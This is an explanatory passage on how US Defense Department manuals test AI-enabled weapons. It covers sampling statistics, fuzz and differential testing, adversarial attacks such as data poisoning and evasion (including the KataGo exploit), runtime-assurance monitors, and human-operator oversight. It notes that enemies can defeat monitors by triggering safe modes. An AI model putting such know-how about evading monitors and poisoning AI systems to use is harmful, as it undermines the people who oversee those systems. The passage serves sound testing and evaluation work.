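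On uncertainty, the Department of Defense requires robust statistical analysis and warns that training software repeatedly on the same data can produce different models. Suppose nine out of ten training runs produce a model that fails once in a million uses, and the tenth produces one that fails once in a thousand. A tester who examines one model has a 90% chance of getting a good one, but the average failure probability across all ten is about 100 times that of a good model. A valid test of one model is therefore weak evidence about the next one trained.

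The manual also requires a set of test data that developers never see. Testers build it from existing scenarios, such as those used in defence planning, and add examples unlike the training data. Keeping the set from developers reduces the risk, which Stroeve identified in aviation, that software performs well partly because it fits the certifiers' model. Testers are also supposed to measure how closely their data match the environment where the system will operate.

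Unusual examples make a test more demanding but distort the overall score. Suppose an image classifier is right about 99.9% of ordinary images and 80% of difficult ones. If half of the test images are difficult, it scores about 90%. If only 1% of images in real use are difficult, its accuracy there is 99.7%. Testers can calculate this figure by weighting the two groups by how often they occur in real use, as in importance sampling. If an enemy can make every image difficult, for example with camouflage, accuracy falls to 80%.

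The enemy can affect the standard measures of performance without fooling the software. One measure in the manual is *precision*, the share of positive classifications that are correct. If each Patriot engagement in 2003 counts as a positive classification, nine out of 11 were correct, a precision of 82%. If the batteries had engaged 90 ballistic missiles and still shot down two friendly aircraft, their precision would have been 98%, although each friendly flight would have been in just as much danger.

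The Department of Defense requires tests of survivability and lethality to include four kinds of attack on the AI itself: data poisoning (tampering with the data it learns from), interrogation (querying it to obtain information), evasion (deceiving it) and extraction of information. The attack on KataGo combined something like interrogation with evasion.

The result of such a test can depend on how many attempts the simulated attacker gets, which the manual doesn't specify. In the earlier example, the ship's attacker tried every tactic five times and had a 97% chance of at least one success with tactic A. If the attacker tries only ten of the 50 possible tactics, once each, that chance falls to 10%.

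### Combinatorial, differential and fuzz testing

The manual gives combinatorial, differential and fuzz testing as examples of modern test techniques. All three look for faults, so they belong with falsification in the classification by Corso and colleagues, and none of them produces a failure rate on its own.

*Combinatorial testing* tries the interactions between a system's inputs. The number of full combinations is usually enormous, so testers often cover only every pair or every set of three. This could expose the weakness in the earlier camera-based braking system, which crashed only if the detector missed three particular frames out of 100. There are 161,700 sets of three frames, and a test in which the detector misses 50 frames covers 19,600 of them. After 100 such tests with randomly chosen frames, fewer than one set would remain uncovered on average. About 12 of the 100 tests would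 end in a crash, whereas the real failure probability was one in a million. Engineers could therefore use the tests to help find the dangerous combination, but not to estimate how often it occurs.

*Differential testing* compares the outputs of similar programs and treats a disagreement as a sign of a fault. Lee and colleagues applied this principle to ACAS X and TCAS, and added a search that favoured likely encounters. The technique cannot detect a mistake if both programs make it. If two image classifiers each misclassify 1% of images, and their mistakes are independent, both misclassify one image in 10,000. If they share half their mistakes, perhaps because they learned from the same data, both misclassify one in 200. An enemy who discovers a shared mistake can exploit it against either program.

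*Fuzz testing* feeds a program random and unexpected inputs. It takes little effort and can find inputs that make software crash. But testers choose these inputs for their variety, so the share that cause a failure doesn't estimate the failure rate in ordinary use or against a thinking opponent. Testers would need the base probability of each input to reweight the results, and a meaningless string of data may not have a sensible one.

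The manual gives these techniques only as examples, so testers may use importance sampling or adaptive stress testing as well. It also calls for test organisations to help shape contracts so that they get access to emulations of the software and documents describing its interfaces. Without that access, they could not easily run a black-box system thousands of times under disturbances they choose.

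### Search methods in developmental testing

Developmental testing takes place earlier, while engineers can still change the design. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends methods for this stage, including adversarial testing, failure path testing, and automated outlier search and boundary testing. Judging by their names, these methods are closer to adaptive stress testing than the manual's techniques are.

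The recommendations also include quantifying risks and plotting how a system's performance improves. Such a curve can mislead if testers keep using the same attacks. For the protected version of KataGo, a curve based on games against earlier adversaries would have shown a large improvement, although a new adversary could still often beat it. To measure progress against an opponent who adapts, testers would have to train a new attacker for each version with the same budget.

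The Department of Defense recommends an interface that lets testers create scenarios, alter sensor readings, inject software faults and repeat a test under the same conditions. This may be its most useful recommendation for adaptive stress testing, because a learning agent needs much of the same control to choose disturbances. The department cautions that injected events may not reproduce the complexity of the real world.

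Another recommendation is to compare autonomous systems with trained human operators, much as self-driving cars are compared with human drivers. The comparison is less informative when there is an opponent. The human baseline comes from tests that challenge people, so a weapon, like KataGo, could exceed it on every task and still have a weakness that no human operator would have.

*Task-based certification* reduces the initial testing by approving a system for a few tasks first and adding others as the evidence grows. Suppose a weapon has five tasks, each with ten enemy tactics, and testers want to show that the failure probability against each tactic is below one in a thousand. By the rule of three, they need about 3,000 runs without a failure per tactic, or 150,000 in total. If they certify one task first, they need 30,000. Limiting approval protects the user only while the system stays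 within the approved task, so testers must also consider whether an enemy could create conditions that the certificate does not cover.

The guidebook also recommends *runtime assurance*, in which a monitor checks the system while it operates and switches it to a safe mode if something goes wrong. This can limit the damage from a failure that nobody predicted, so it is useful even when the failure rate is unknown. The Department of Defense acknowledges that defining the boundary of safe behaviour and checking it in real time are difficult. For a weapon, the safe mode can also be a weakness. If an air defence system stops firing whenever its monitor detects unusual radar signals, an enemy can disable it by producing such signals.

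### When an operator approves each attack

Some weapons could attack without an operator's approval, but their users choose to keep a person in control. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. A drone can identify a target by itself, but an operator makes the final decision to attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. The system being tested therefore includes the operator.

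Suppose a drone proposes the wrong target once in 1,000 attacks and its operator catches 90% of these mistakes. The combined failure probability is one in 10,000. If an enemy jams the radio link, the operator cannot catch any of them. The drone must then either continue alone, which makes failure ten times as likely, or stop, which lets the enemy prevent the attack. Testers would therefore have to report the failure probability separately with and without the link.

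Operators also create a problem for importance sampling. To estimate how often they miss the drone's mistakes, with a relative error of 10%, testers need about 900 mistakes. At the natural rate of one in a thousand, that would take 900,000 simulated attacks, so testers would want the drone to propose a wrong target in, say, half of the trials. But operators who see a mistake in every other trial may become more alert than those who see one in a thousand. An importance weight corrects for how often a scenario occurs in the test, but not for a change in the operator's behaviour. Testers could mix a few planted mistakes into long, ordinary sessions, but they would then need many more trials.

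The Department of Defense requires operational testers to evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. The time available matters as much as the operator's skill. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had only about a minute to decide.

According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, a British policy of November 2024 also calls for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles call for appropriate judgement and clear human responsibility. Before testers can apply such principles, somebody has to turn them into measurable quantities, such as how often an operator stops a mistaken attack in the time a real engagement allows.
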